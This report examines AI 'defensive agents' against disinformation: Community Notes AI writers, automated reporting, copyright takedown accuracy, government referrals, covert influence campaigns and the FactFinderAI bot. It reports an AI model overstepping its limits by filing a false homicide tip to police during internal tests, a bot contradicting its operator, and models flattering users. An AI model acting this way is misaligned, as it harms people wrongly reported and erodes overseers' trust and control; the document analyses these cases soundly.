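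Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. One likely reason is a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters, too few for most notes to appear, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The posts may also have been harder to write notes for, since 77% had attracted no other note. Asking people to edit notes as well as judge them takes more of their time, which is already in short supply on Community Notes.

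### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte, a researcher at Harvard, proposed a rule in November 2026 that would make fuller use of the ratings people already give. X would publish a note once its ratings were at least as strong as those of several already published notes. X has not adopted the rule.

The rule summarises each note's ratings in eight numbers, four for each political side: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong leanings. To qualify, a note must do at least as well on all eight numbers as five previously published notes, and no rejected note may have done at least as well as it on all eight. It also needs support worth about eight typical ratings, and it must still qualify if one imaginary, strongly negative rating is added.

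"Precedent" here refers only to the pattern of ratings. A new note on vaccines could qualify because its ratings were better than those of five old notes on football, but people would still have to rate it. Li, De and colleagues had raised the more radical possibility of software attaching an already approved note to similar posts. The software would then apply one human judgement, including any mistake in it, to many posts that no rater had seen.

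Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 past notes. It would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X published, an increase of 39%. Where both methods published a note, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Laprevotte checked quality using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. The added notes received favourable ratings 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X had published.

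People would therefore still decide which notes appear, but fewer of them would have to agree on each one. X's filter for one-sided support had blocked more than a third of the added notes. Some notes would also appear too early. Of those the rule published before X's usual two-week deadline for final decisions, 34% no longer qualified after later ratings came in, and these would stay up unless X rechecked them.

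In Laprevotte's simulations, the rule also made it harder for one account to block notes but easier for a group to get them published. One established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's method. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. An operator that submits thousands of notes a month would therefore gain more from the help of a few friendly raters.

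AI writers' daily limits would rise too, unless X changed the formula. In the earlier example, 39% more helpful notes would raise the writer's total from 15 in every 100 to about 21. Its hit rate would rise from 10% to 16%, and its limit from 50 notes a day to about 260, all of which would go to the same volunteers to rate.

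## What goes wrong when agents report accounts and posts?

X limits how many notes an AI writer can send to its volunteer raters, and lowers the limit when they reject too many. An agent that reports posts to a platform rarely faces such a strict test. It submits a form, and someone else has to check whether the complaint is correct.

### Cheap to send, expensive to check

Suppose an agent files 10,000 reports a day at one cent each, which costs its operator $100. If a reviewer needs three minutes to read each post and its thread and check the post against the rules, the platform needs 500 hours of review a day, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. At $20 an hour, the platform pays $10,000 a day. If only 31% of the reports are correct, as with the first detector in the base-rate example, reviewers spend 345 of those hours on legitimate posts.

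The operator has little reason to prevent mistaken reports, because they waste the platform's time rather than the operator's. A mistaken public reply embarrasses the operator, but usually only the recipient sees a mistaken report.

A platform that receives more reports than its staff can read has to hire more people, let the queue grow or use software. A longer queue delays help for people with urgent complaints, so a large platform will probably use software.

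Two automated checks in a row can work well if they make different mistakes. The agent in the base-rate example reported 28,800 posts, 9,000 of them correctly. If the platform runs its own detector on these posts, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, it confirms 8,100 of the correct reports and only about 400 of the wrong ones, so precision rises to 95%. But if both systems use the same language model and make identical mistakes, the platform confirms all 28,800 reports, and precision stays at 31%. Real systems will fall between these two cases, and an operator can't easily tell where.

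An agent may mistake a journalist's debunking of a rumour for the rumour itself and report it. The platform's classifier may make the same mistake and hide the post, and software may then reject the journalist's appeal. The journalist would lose an audience even though nobody at the platform or the organisation running the agent had decided to hide the post or knew that it was hidden.

### The precedent of copyright notices

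Automated copyright notices are the longest-running example of software that reports other people's content. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an online service avoids liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material when a copyright holder sends a notice. Large copyright holders later began using software to search for copies and send the notices. Google Search received fewer than 100 removal requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*.

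In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) checked how accurate these requests were. They took every notice that companies had submitted to Lumen, a public archive, between May and October 2013. The notices contained more than 108 million requests, each usually to remove one link. They drew a random sample of 1,826, all apparently automated, and had trained law students compare the work named in each request with the page it targeted.

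In 4.2% of the requests, the reported page clearly did not contain the work in question, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes in six months. A notice on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and one for the series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. A notice for the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher* targeted the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent".

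In all, 28.4% of the requests raised questions about their validity. The main problems were:

| Problem | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Hard to locate the material the sender wanted removed | 10.6% |
| Possible "fair use", which US law allows without permission, such as some remixes and teaching material | 7.3% |
| No clear identification of the copyrighted work | 4.6% |
| Page did not match the copyrighted work | 4.2% |
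| Complaint about something other than copyright | 2.3% |

A questionable request may still be justified, so the 28.4% of requests were not necessarily all mistakes. But the researchers may also have missed some mistakes. They could not inspect the material in 26% of cases, mostly because the page was gone, and they assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise.

Some senders weren't checking their own systems. One company, MarkMonitor/DtecNet, sent more than 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had shut down the year before. This error was avoidable, since two big music-industry senders had stopped targeting the best-known of these sites soon after it closed.

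Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that news coverage treated Urban and colleagues' findings as if they applied to all copyright notices. This criticism of the coverage is fair, because Google Web Search received 99.8% of the requests and the data exclude YouTube. Urban and colleagues also warn against extrapolating to other services. Google helped to fund their research, but they state that it had no say in the methods and did not see the results before publication.

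People who send notices themselves are no more careful than automated senders. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person sent more than half of these requests, but even without hers, 36.8% raised serious questions. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, that human senders are worse on average, and that the trouble with automation is that it makes meaningful human review difficult or impossible. He described "notice sending robots talking to notice receiving robots", with nobody looking at the content.

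Reporting disinformation is harder than reporting copyright infringement. A copyright bot looks for a specific song or film, and a person can settle most mismatches by opening the link. A defensive agent has to decide whether a claim is false, so its reports are unlikely to be more accurate than copyright notices from systems of similar quality. Current models should at least avoid mistakes as crude as confusing Usher with the House of Usher.

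### How recipients of copyright notices responded

Urban and colleagues also surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Most of the services still received few notices and had people read them. The services that received the most notices had replaced human review with software for the vast majority, sometimes processing them within minutes. Some also installed filters that block material before anyone complains.

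Many services removed content even when they doubted the complaint, and four removed everything senders asked them to. The law encourages this because a service that wrongly keeps a copy online can owe up to $150,000 per work, while someone who sends a false notice owes only the damages the victim can prove in court. One service with a careful review board described each refusal as "betting the company".

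A user can dispute a removal by sending a counter-notice, and the service may then restore the material if the complainant does not sue. But only one of the services and senders reported receiving more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many had received none. Users have to give the complainant their name and address, and many are afraid of a lawsuit. Even a successful user has to wait at least ten days, which is a long time for a post about an election. A search engine doesn't have to tell a website's owner that it has removed a link. A reporting agent could therefore make many mistakes and still draw very few appeals.

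Services also gave the least scrutiny to their biggest senders. Several always had a person read notices from unknown senders, while Google ran a programme for trusted senders that supplied more than 95% of the requests in the main sample. This was sensible, because many of the unknown senders made worse mistakes. But an earlier study by Daniel Seng, which Urban and colleagues cite, found that Google accepted 96.2% of requests from trusted senders on average, slightly less than its reported rate for all senders. Three of the trusted senders had rates below 86%. A defensive agent with a good record could earn similar trust and keep it after a software update made it worse, unless the platform regularly checked a random sample of its reports.

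The threat of damages does not apply to disinformation, since most false claims are legal and a platform often risks nothing by leaving them up. That should make platforms less eager to remove posts, but they still have to handle the volume of reports, and the cheapest way to do so is to automate the decisions.

### Words of Iron

Copyright holders mostly report sites that offer pirated files. In a political conflict, people also report their opponents, as with the website Words of Iron during the war in Gaza.

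DFRLab's *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* describes how the site worked. Israel Tech Guard, a volunteer group formed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, built it. Its founder told the Israeli technology site CTech that the project was a joint initiative with several government offices, including the Ministry for Diaspora Affairs. Visitors could choose to "share a response" or "report content". Those who chose to respond saw a post and a ready-made reply, and if they were logged in to X, they only had to press publish. Those who chose to report saw a post that the site called false or "anti-Israel", with instructions for reporting it. Each click added to a score, and users who reached the daily goal earned a "Hasbara hero" badge ("hasbara" is Hebrew for Israel's public diplomacy).

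People sent the replies and reports on Words of Iron, so it was not an autonomous agent. In January 2024 it added a browser extension, "Auto Pilot", to automate more of the supportive replies, but DFRLab did not test the extension. Still, the site automated the work that had limited earlier campaigns. Volunteers no longer had to find a post, decide what was wrong with it or write anything.

The site's choice of targets was its most serious fault. Some were accounts known for spreading false information, such as the influencer Jackson Hinkle's. Others belonged to the Palestinian journalists Yara Eid and Bisan Owda, and to a group called Scottish Jews Against Zionism. A post can easily be anti-Israel without being false, so a tool that lists both kinds together encourages its users to report accurate posts they dislike. A defensive agent would also report accurate posts if its operator defined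 disinformation as whatever harms the operator's side.

It is hard to say what the reports achieved. The hashtag #wordsofiron appeared on X more than 40,000 times in five months, from more than 5,000 accounts, but its use peaked on 13 October and quickly fell. In two weeks, more than 600 accounts posted the same sentence over 1,400 times. These figures count replies, because reports leave no public trace. DFRLab saw at least 14 posts by the journalist Daizy Gedeon on the site's reporting list. Facebook later removed two of them, but nobody outside Facebook can tell whether the reports were the reason.

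Opponents could also use the list. In December 2023 the TikTok influencer Guy Christensen, whose own posts had appeared on it at least 24 times, asked his followers to support the posts listed for removal and report those listed for promotion.

### Mass reporting against critics

Other campaigns have used false reports to silence people. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Some of its members created accounts that impersonated an activist, then used them to report the real account as the impostor. In April 2022 Meta described a network of about 200 accounts run from Russia that filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of false complaints against individual targets, mostly in Ukraine and Russia. The members coordinated in a group disguised as a cooking group.

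People ran these campaigns, and Meta found them partly because many linked accounts were reporting the same targets. An AI agent could vary the wording, cite a different rule each time and spread its reports over several weeks, which would make the pattern much harder to find. A well-meaning operator could cause similar harm by accident. If 50 volunteers run copies of the same agent, the copies can all misread a post in the same way and file 50 complaints that look independent.

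### When governments send the reports

Governments also report posts, through what are called referrals. Officials tell a platform that a post seems to break the platform's rules, and the platform decides what to do. The officials don't need a court order, or even a law that bans the post.

Officials say they may know things a platform doesn't, such as intelligence that links an account to a foreign state, and that a referral is much faster than a court case. They also point out that anyone may report a post and that the platform can refuse. Critics answer that a company may not feel free to refuse a government that regulates it. They add that referrals let officials remove lawful speech they could not ban openly, and that the author usually doesn't learn who complained.

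Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, sends such requests about incitement and support for terrorism, among other things. Human Rights Watch reported in December 2023 that the unit had sent platforms about 9,500 requests between 7 October and mid-November, and that the platforms had complied with 94% of them. That is roughly 250 requests a day. The compliance rate alone doesn't show whether the unit chose its targets well or the platforms deferred to it. The notices to Google had a similar acceptance rate despite their flaws.

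Two civil-rights groups, Adalah and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, had challenged the unit's practice in Israel's Supreme Court, which dismissed their petition in April 2021. The court held that the groups had not shown enough evidence that the requests had harmed particular users, and stressed that platforms made the final decision. But users can hardly supply that evidence if they never learn that a state lawyer reported their posts.

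The UK's Counter Disinformation Unit, set up in 2019, had the narrower official task of finding misleading narratives about subjects such as Covid-19 and referring posts that it thought broke a platform's terms. The government said that the unit could not order removals and that it studied narratives rather than individuals. In January 2023, the campaign group Big Brother Watch published documents showing that government units working on disinformation had logged criticism of pandemic policy by politicians, journalists and academics. The documents don't prove that officials tried to silence these people, because logging a post is different from referring it to a platform. Regular counts of the unit's referrals and their outcomes would have helped to answer that charge, but the unit did not publish them. The government renamed it the National Security Online Information Team in 2023.

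India's Sahyog portal puts more pressure on platforms. The home ministry launched it in October 2024 to automate the sending of notices alleging that content is unlawful, and agencies across the country can use it. A platform that ignores a notice risks losing its legal protection for what users post, so the notices are closer to orders than to the British referrals. The government says it needs the portal to remove illegal material quickly. X argued in court that the portal let large numbers of officials demand removals without the safeguards in India's formal blocking procedure. The Karnataka High Court rejected this challenge in September 2025, and X said it would appeal.

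Reuters reported in 2025 that Indian authorities had told X to remove about 1,400 posts or accounts between March 2024 and June 2025. Some notices concerned fake images and other false content, while others targeted satirical cartoons and news reports about a deadly crush at a New Delhi railway station.

As far as public records show, officials in all three countries chose the posts themselves, so none of these systems was a defensive agent. An agent could find and refer thousands of posts a day, leaving platforms even less time to question each one. Publishing the number of referrals, the rule cited in each and the share that platforms refused would at least let outsiders notice when a government's reports became less accurate or more political. Covert state activity under false names is a separate problem.

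### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filed a false report with the police, and no one noticed for more than two months. Anthropic had given the model the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", not countering disinformation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's account.

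One of those pages described an unsolved murder and included a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information, and that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form on the night of 18 July.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and reports that the cases found had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The company thinks the model was only producing example text and was not trying to mislead anyone, though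 it says this view may change.

The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. This also meant that no detective read the tip and questioned its source. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it only when the company told them in October, and called the delay "unacceptable".

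Spam filters may not catch other false reports as they did in this case. The tip was vague and anonymous, whereas a defensive agent would normally name an account, link to a post and cite a rule, so its mistaken reports would look much more like genuine complaints. Even this vague tip might well have reached a detective if it had named a real person.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The operator of a reporting agent can't do that, because the agent has to submit forms on live websites. But the operator can keep a copy of every report, have a person check a random sample each day, and include a working contact address in each report so that recipients can ask about it if they have doubts.

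## What have state counter-disinformation operations shown?

People linked to Western militaries have also fought disinformation through fake accounts that posed as locals. Unlike officials who refer posts to platforms, they hid who they were. These operations are the nearest precedent for a military running defensive agents, although people did most of the work and software mainly helped with posting. FactFinderAI, an automated account on X, was much closer to a defensive agent, but nobody has established that a state ran it.

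### France and Russia in the Central African Republic and Mali

On 15 December 2020 Facebook removed three networks of fake accounts aimed mainly at African countries, two from Russia and one from France. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia* (Gleicher and Agranovich, 2020), written by two of the company's security officials, linked both Russian networks to people who had worked with the Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind the 2016 operation on Twitter. It linked the French network to "individuals associated with French military", but did not say that the army or the government had ordered the operation. According to NDTV, Facebook told the Associated Press that it had never before acted against a network tied to people associated with a Western government.

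The French operators had a real opponent in the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency, founded the mercenary group Wagner and had mining interests in the Central African Republic. His network there praised Russia's role and attacked France and the UN mission. Facebook took down several of his African networks on 30 October 2019. Within weeks, according to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *More-Troll Kombat* (2020), which is based on account data from Facebook, the French operators working on the Central African Republic turned almost entirely to the subject of Russian trolls. On 20 November they gave a fake account a photo of the boxer Muhammad Ali and used the account to create a Facebook group called "Anti fake news Centrafrique".

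The Russians created more than 40 new accounts and pages between January and March 2020, probably to replace the ones they had lost and not in answer to the French. The contest then went through four stages:

1. Both sides posted their own material in the same popular local groups.
2. They began to call each other's posts fake and to investigate each other. A French persona, "Martin Kossipé", pointed out that one page was registered to a Russian phone number. A Russian persona ran a reverse image search to discredit a post about Russia, but the screenshot showed a browser set to Russian.
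3. They shared some of each other's posts, and at least four French accounts befriended at least three Russian ones. The researchers could not work out why.
4. In May 2020 a Russian persona, "Eric Humez", claimed that Kossipé had invited him to join a team writing against Russia. If this is true, the French either tried to recruit a Russian troll by mistake or set a trap for one.

Both sides were often right about each other, but they also accused bystanders. Humez named three accounts as French, but only two were in the network that Facebook removed. Russian accounts attacked Corbeau News, a publication critical of Russia that seems to have had no part in the French operation, and one posed as a repentant former Corbeau journalist. The operators on both sides spent months on a single country and knew its Facebook groups well. An agent that hunts for foreign trolls in a language it handles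 badly would probably accuse more bystanders than they did.

The French operators also made up evidence. In October 2020 they shared a photo that supposedly showed 1,000 Russian mercenaries arriving secretly in Africa. It was a mirrored and recoloured picture of Russian military medics landing in Kyrgyzstan to help with Covid-19. In another case they added the silhouette of an armed white man to a photo of gold miners in Congo. They avoided the coming election, whereas the Russians campaigned for President Faustin-Archange Touadéra.

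The French operation drew little attention. "Anti fake news Centrafrique" had 34 followers, and the most popular video on the operation's YouTube channel about Russia had 151 views. Posts typically drew fewer than 20 likes or shares, and most of the people who responded seem to have belonged to the two networks. The operators did slightly better in Mali, where one page reached 4,759 followers. They had started there in 2018, and mostly praised French, UN and Malian troops and mocked jihadists. The Russian page supporting Touadéra had about 50,000 followers, though operators can buy followers, and the Russian network spent about $38,000 on ads in total.

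A 2018 report by research centres of the French foreign and armed forces ministries had warned against this kind of operation, because exposure would damage the credibility of its source and strengthen the people it was meant to undermine. The events of 2020 support the warning about credibility better than the one about strengthening opponents, because the operation had so few viewers that it can't have done Prigozhin much good or much harm. In October 2019, Facebook removed most of Prigozhin's accounts in the Central African Republic at once. Although he rebuilt within months, the French operators achieved nothing comparable in a year of posting cartoons and accusations.

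### The covert American accounts

Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts in July and August 2022. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) describes the accounts' activity as a series of campaigns over almost five years that promoted the interests of the US and its allies and opposed Russia, China and Iran. Meta gave the US as the country of origin and Twitter gave the US and Britain, but neither company named an organisation behind the accounts.

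The operators used methods familiar from Russian and Iranian campaigns, such as AI-generated faces and invented news outlets. One outlet, Vostochnaya Pravda, claimed to debunk myths about Central Asia with "absolute" facts. Much of the content criticised Russia's invasion of Ukraine or praised American aid, and some of it linked to real news reports. The content also included outlandish claims. DiResta (2026), a co-author of *Unheard Voice*, recalls in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* a rumour that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing.

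The operators had automated part of the work, or at least coordinated it very tightly. Accounts in three of the four regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, and accounts in two groups typically posted about 15 or 30 minutes apart. This looks like the work of scheduling software, which controls the timing of posts but doesn't write them.

Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the average tweet from the covert accounts received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. Two videos reached hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook, though one of them was about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

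The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. This is the closest thing to a comparison of open and covert messaging in these cases, and it favours openness. The evidence is weak, though, because the open accounts may have had more time, more money or more interesting material.

### The campaign against a Chinese vaccine

In March 2020 Chinese officials claimed without evidence that an American service member might have brought Covid-19 to Wuhan. Networks of fake accounts spread a similar story about a US Army laboratory. According to a Reuters *Special Report* published in June 2024, the Pentagon responded with a secret campaign that told Filipinos not to trust Chinese masks, test kits or vaccines. It could have responded with evidence about where the virus first appeared.

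Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. The accounts posed as Filipinos and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus", and almost all were created in the summer of 2020. The US military also ran a version for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, which emphasized a disputed claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. The Chinese manufacturer Sinovac has said its vaccine contains no pork materials. The campaign began in spring 2020 and ended in mid-2021. Sinovac's vaccine was the first to reach the Philippines, in March 2021, and remained the main one there for about a year.

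A Pentagon spokeswoman told Reuters that the military uses social media to counter "malign influence attacks" on the US and its allies, and pointed out that China had falsely blamed the US for the pandemic. Commanders also worried that Chinese medical aid was drawing the Philippines and its neighbours towards Beijing. One senior officer involved said they had been looking at "how we could drag China through the mud".

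At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time for such an operation. Their opposition might have stopped it in earlier years. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when running psychological operations against China and Russia.

Facebook's staff spotted the fake accounts easily and warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020. The military asked the company to leave them up because many were used for counterterrorism. It promised to stop posting about Covid but did not. Facebook took the matter to President Biden's National Security Council early in 2021, and the council ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages that spring. Reuters still found some posted that April. The public learned of the campaign three years later.

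Reuters could not determine how much harm the campaign did, including how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But vaccines had been available for only about three months, and a scare over a dengue vaccine had already damaged public trust, both of which may also have kept vaccination low.

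The campaign had shifted from countering a false claim to discrediting the country that spread it, which made a vaccine seem a fair target. A defensive agent could shift in the same way if its operator rewarded it for reducing China's popularity, because frightening people about a vaccine might well earn a higher reward than a dull correction about the origin of a virus.

### What the Pentagon changed

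Facebook's complaints led to an internal review in late 2021, which widened after *Unheard Voice* appeared. In September 2022 Colin Kahl, the undersecretary of defense for policy, gave military commands until October to account for their online psychological operations, according to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*. The Pentagon's spokesman confirmed a review but would not say whether the accounts in question belonged to the military (Malay Mail, 2022).

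A senior defence official told Reuters that the review had found other messages "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. The Pentagon withdrew parts of Esper's order. Commanders must now work closely with US diplomats in the country they want to influence, and the rules restrict messages aimed at broad populations. The audit also blamed the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for hiding the accounts' origin poorly, and military leaders for controlling their contractors too loosely. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

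The newer approach seems to be to buy advertising for articles instead of inventing people to spread them. DiResta identified seven news-style websites, several launched in 2023, with technical links to older sites that acknowledged military sponsorship. General Dynamics IT runs Google ads for all seven, which publicly links the contractor to the sites but does not prove who commissions the articles.

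Paid promotion produces far larger audiences. Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America, got more than 56 million views on 227 X posts, or about 250,000 per post. The site's English-language account posted similar material but averaged 18 views per post, apparently because nobody paid to promote it. Views show only that a post appeared on people's screens, and DiResta had no measure of whether anyone changed their mind.

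The articles were mostly accurate. DiResta used two language models to help review 42 articles from Entorno Diario and found one major factual error. The slant came from which stories were chosen and how they were framed. About 70% of the 553 articles she recovered mentioned China, and none seemed to present its activity in the region favourably. One article linked the murder of a woman in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital.

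Some readers were suspicious enough to ask Grok about the articles, including about 31 times for Entorno Diario. Grok assessed the individual claims, but none of the replies that DiResta read mentioned that the US government funded the site. A defensive agent that checks posts one claim at a time would also let most of this material through, whichever government had paid for it. To detect the slant, the agent would need to check who funds a site and what the site never covers.

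### FactFinderAI

FactFinderAI presented itself as a neutral voice that countered "misinformation" about the war in Gaza with AI-generated facts. It mostly took Israel's side, almost always in replies to strangers. The New Arab's *Israeli ‘propaganda’ AI bot turns itself into 'pro-Palestine machine'* (2025) reports that it had posted 151,000 replies and only 15 posts of its own by the end of January 2025. Arab News' *Israeli-designed AI bot publishes pro-Palestinian messages* dates the bot's development to the start of Israel's offensive in October 2023. If it ran from then on, it averaged more than 300 replies a day.

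The Israeli newspaper Haaretz and the watchdog group FakeReporter exposed the bot's mistakes. It denied that an Israeli family had died in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Under a post praising ethnic diversity in the Israeli army, it called the soldiers "white colonizers in apartheid Israel". It also urged Germany to recognise a Palestinian state, recommended a pro-Palestinian account for accurate news and attacked Israel's official account on X.

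In another mistake, the bot replied to a pro-Israel influencer who had posted pictures of three women whom Hamas was about to release. It wrote that the hostages in the post were "not accurate" and that Hamas had recently released a group of women, children and foreign nationals. That description fits the truce of November 2023, more than a year earlier, so the model may have been using old news. A fact-checking agent that can't detect when its information is out of date will make this error most often in fast-moving stories, where people most want a quick answer.

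The bot also contradicted itself. It had repeatedly attacked UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and backed calls to cut its funding, but at other times it praised the agency's essential services (Middle East Eye's *'White colonizers': Pro-Israel AI account turns against Zionism*). The operator has not explained how the system worked. One plausible explanation is that the model had no record of its earlier replies and picked up the language of whatever post it was answering. Omer Benjakob, who reported the story for Haaretz, blamed a lack of "strong editorial guardrails", according to Dawn.

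These examples show little about how often the bot was wrong, because journalists chose the most striking ones. Even if only 0.1% of its replies had gone against the operator's wishes, that would be about 150 replies, and a handful was enough for news outlets across the Middle East to run the story. The account had only about 3,600 followers, but this understates its reach, since people reading the original post can also see the reply.

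Haaretz could not determine whether the Israeli government had funded the FactFinderAI bot or activists had built it on their own. FakeReporter traced connections between the bot and pro-Israel activists, including a woman who works for Act.il, which campaigns against boycotts of Israel. L'Orient Today's *When a pro-Israeli bot turns against its own* relays Haaretz's finding that the government had spent at least 2 million shekels (about $550,000) on public-diplomacy projects using AI since the war began, including Hasbara Commando, a program designed to generate pro-Israel comments automatically. The Ministry of Diaspora Affairs confirmed that it uses AI to achieve its goals.

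### Rebuttals under a government's own name

The French ministries' 2018 report recommended that governments leave most of the answering of disinformation to journalists, platforms and civil society. The French government has since moved towards answering it openly. In September 2025 its foreign ministry launched French Response, an account on X that replies to false claims about France, often sarcastically. The ministry runs the account openly, so it does not risk being exposed as the source. The account attracts a lot of attention, but no published study seems to have tested whether its replies make readers' beliefs more accurate.

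The French army also tried open rebuttal in Mali. In April 2022, just after it handed over its base at Gossi, a Twitter account accused it of leaving behind a mass grave. The army published drone footage that it said showed Russian mercenaries covering bodies with sand near the base. Journalists could examine the video themselves, which nobody could do with the claims of "Martin Kossipé". The video did not win over Mali's military government, which accused France of spying, and the last French troops left that August. Relations had long been deteriorating, so that result is not a fair measure of the video.

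Taiwan has the best-known system of rapid correction. During the pandemic, ministries tried to answer a spreading rumour within a couple of hours, with a short text and a picture that people would enjoy sharing. When a false story led people to stockpile toilet paper in early 2020, Premier Su Tseng-chang's office published a cartoon of him wiggling his bottom, with a caption saying that everyone has only one. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, said that the panic buying died down within a day or two. But Tang had helped design the approach, and panic buying tends to fade once shops restock, so it is unknown how much the cartoon helped.

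The stronger argument for open rebuttal is that its mistakes are easier to challenge and correct, since none of this evidence proves that it works. A ministry that publishes a false statement under its own name can expect journalists to challenge it the same day, and can correct it in the same place. The Pentagon hid its role in its anti-vaccine posts, so a Filipino doctor who saw them would not have known whom to challenge.

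Open rebuttal also involves tasks that current AI does well. Software could watch for rumours, find the relevant official data and draft a correction within minutes for a press officer to approve. Taiwan's ministries responded quickly without defensive agents, so a government would not have to drop human approval to answer most rumours fast enough.

### What militaries say they want from AI agents

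A US Special Operations Command wish list of technology it hopes to buy within five to seven years is the clearest statement of military ambitions. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025), the command wants "agentic" AI (teams of language models with specialised roles) to increase the scale of its influence operations. It argues that the online environment moves too fast for its personnel to keep up. It wants software that can collect posts, analyse the situation, respond in line with military objectives and "suppress dissenting arguments".

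In that phrase, "suppress" seems to mean drowning out or discrediting an argument, since the command can't delete posts on someone else's platform. The command also wants to study the profiles and networks of people who try to "counter or discredit our messages" so it can tailor messages to them. That description would include journalists and fact-checkers who exposed a false American claim. The wording doesn't limit the software to countering false claims.

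This is a plan, and there is no public evidence that the command has such a system in operation. Some of the individual functions do exist elsewhere:

| What the command wants | Closest documented use | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds posts and replies to them | FactFinderAI | No established link to a state |
| Messages tailored to individual critics | The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit | Researchers checked the comments by hand, and users had invited counterarguments |
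| Tests on simulated people and whole societies | Kronfeld and colleagues' 18 simulated pro-Russian users | A small academic study that posted nothing |
| Source material that supporters can cite | An article under the name of the French persona Martin Kossipé | It dates from 2020, before current language models |

The command's spokesman told The Intercept that Pentagon policy requires human oversight and decision-making for all such tools, and that its operations do not target Americans. He did not say whether a person would approve each message or only the overall campaign. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* reports that Special Operations Command has also asked for agentic AI to control unmanned systems, so a procurement notice that mentions agentic AI is not always about propaganda.

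China may be further ahead. The New York Times reported that the Chinese firm GoLaxy had developed software that scans social media and produces tailored propaganda, and had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the US military, told The Intercept that countering such campaigns probably requires AI on a similar scale.

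In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, where he is a fellow, Yayboke makes a related case for going on the offensive. He argues that choosing the right audience and moment matters as much as the message. Under his proposal, one group of agents would identify influential sites and accounts in a closed country such as Russia or Iran, and people would check that list. Other agents would collect new material from those sources, filter it, flag changes in mood and suggest when and where to place a message. They could also write the message. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI.

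He would ban these tools at home, forbid content that encourages harm to civilians and keep people at "multiple points of control". These limits are stricter than the command's wish list, but he doesn't say whether a person has to read a message before it goes out, which is the detail that matters most for autonomy. A rule against encouraging harm might not have stopped the vaccine campaign either, because its planners were not thinking about public health.

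Other experts who spoke to The Intercept were doubtful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the same technology serves both defensive and offensive uses, and that attackers can hijack agents and divert them. Emerson Brooking of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a former Pentagon adviser, thought AI tended to make these campaigns "stupider, not more effective", partly because an officer who knows little about a country may rely on a model that tells him what he wants to hear. Models have become far more capable since he spoke in August 2025, but a fluent model can still give users the answers they want, and an officer who doesn't know the country would find this harder to spot.

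### What automation would change

The covert operations failed even though they posted often. The Central Asian group, the busiest in *Unheard Voice*, peaked at almost 200 posts a day, and FactFinderAI averaged more than that from a single account. At an average of 0.49 likes per post, 200 posts get about 100 likes. An agent that wrote 20,000 posts a day might get 10,000 likes, but each post would still average less than one, and the platform would be much more likely to notice the accounts. Automated replies under popular posts might reach more people, but so would advertising, which an operator can buy without an agent.

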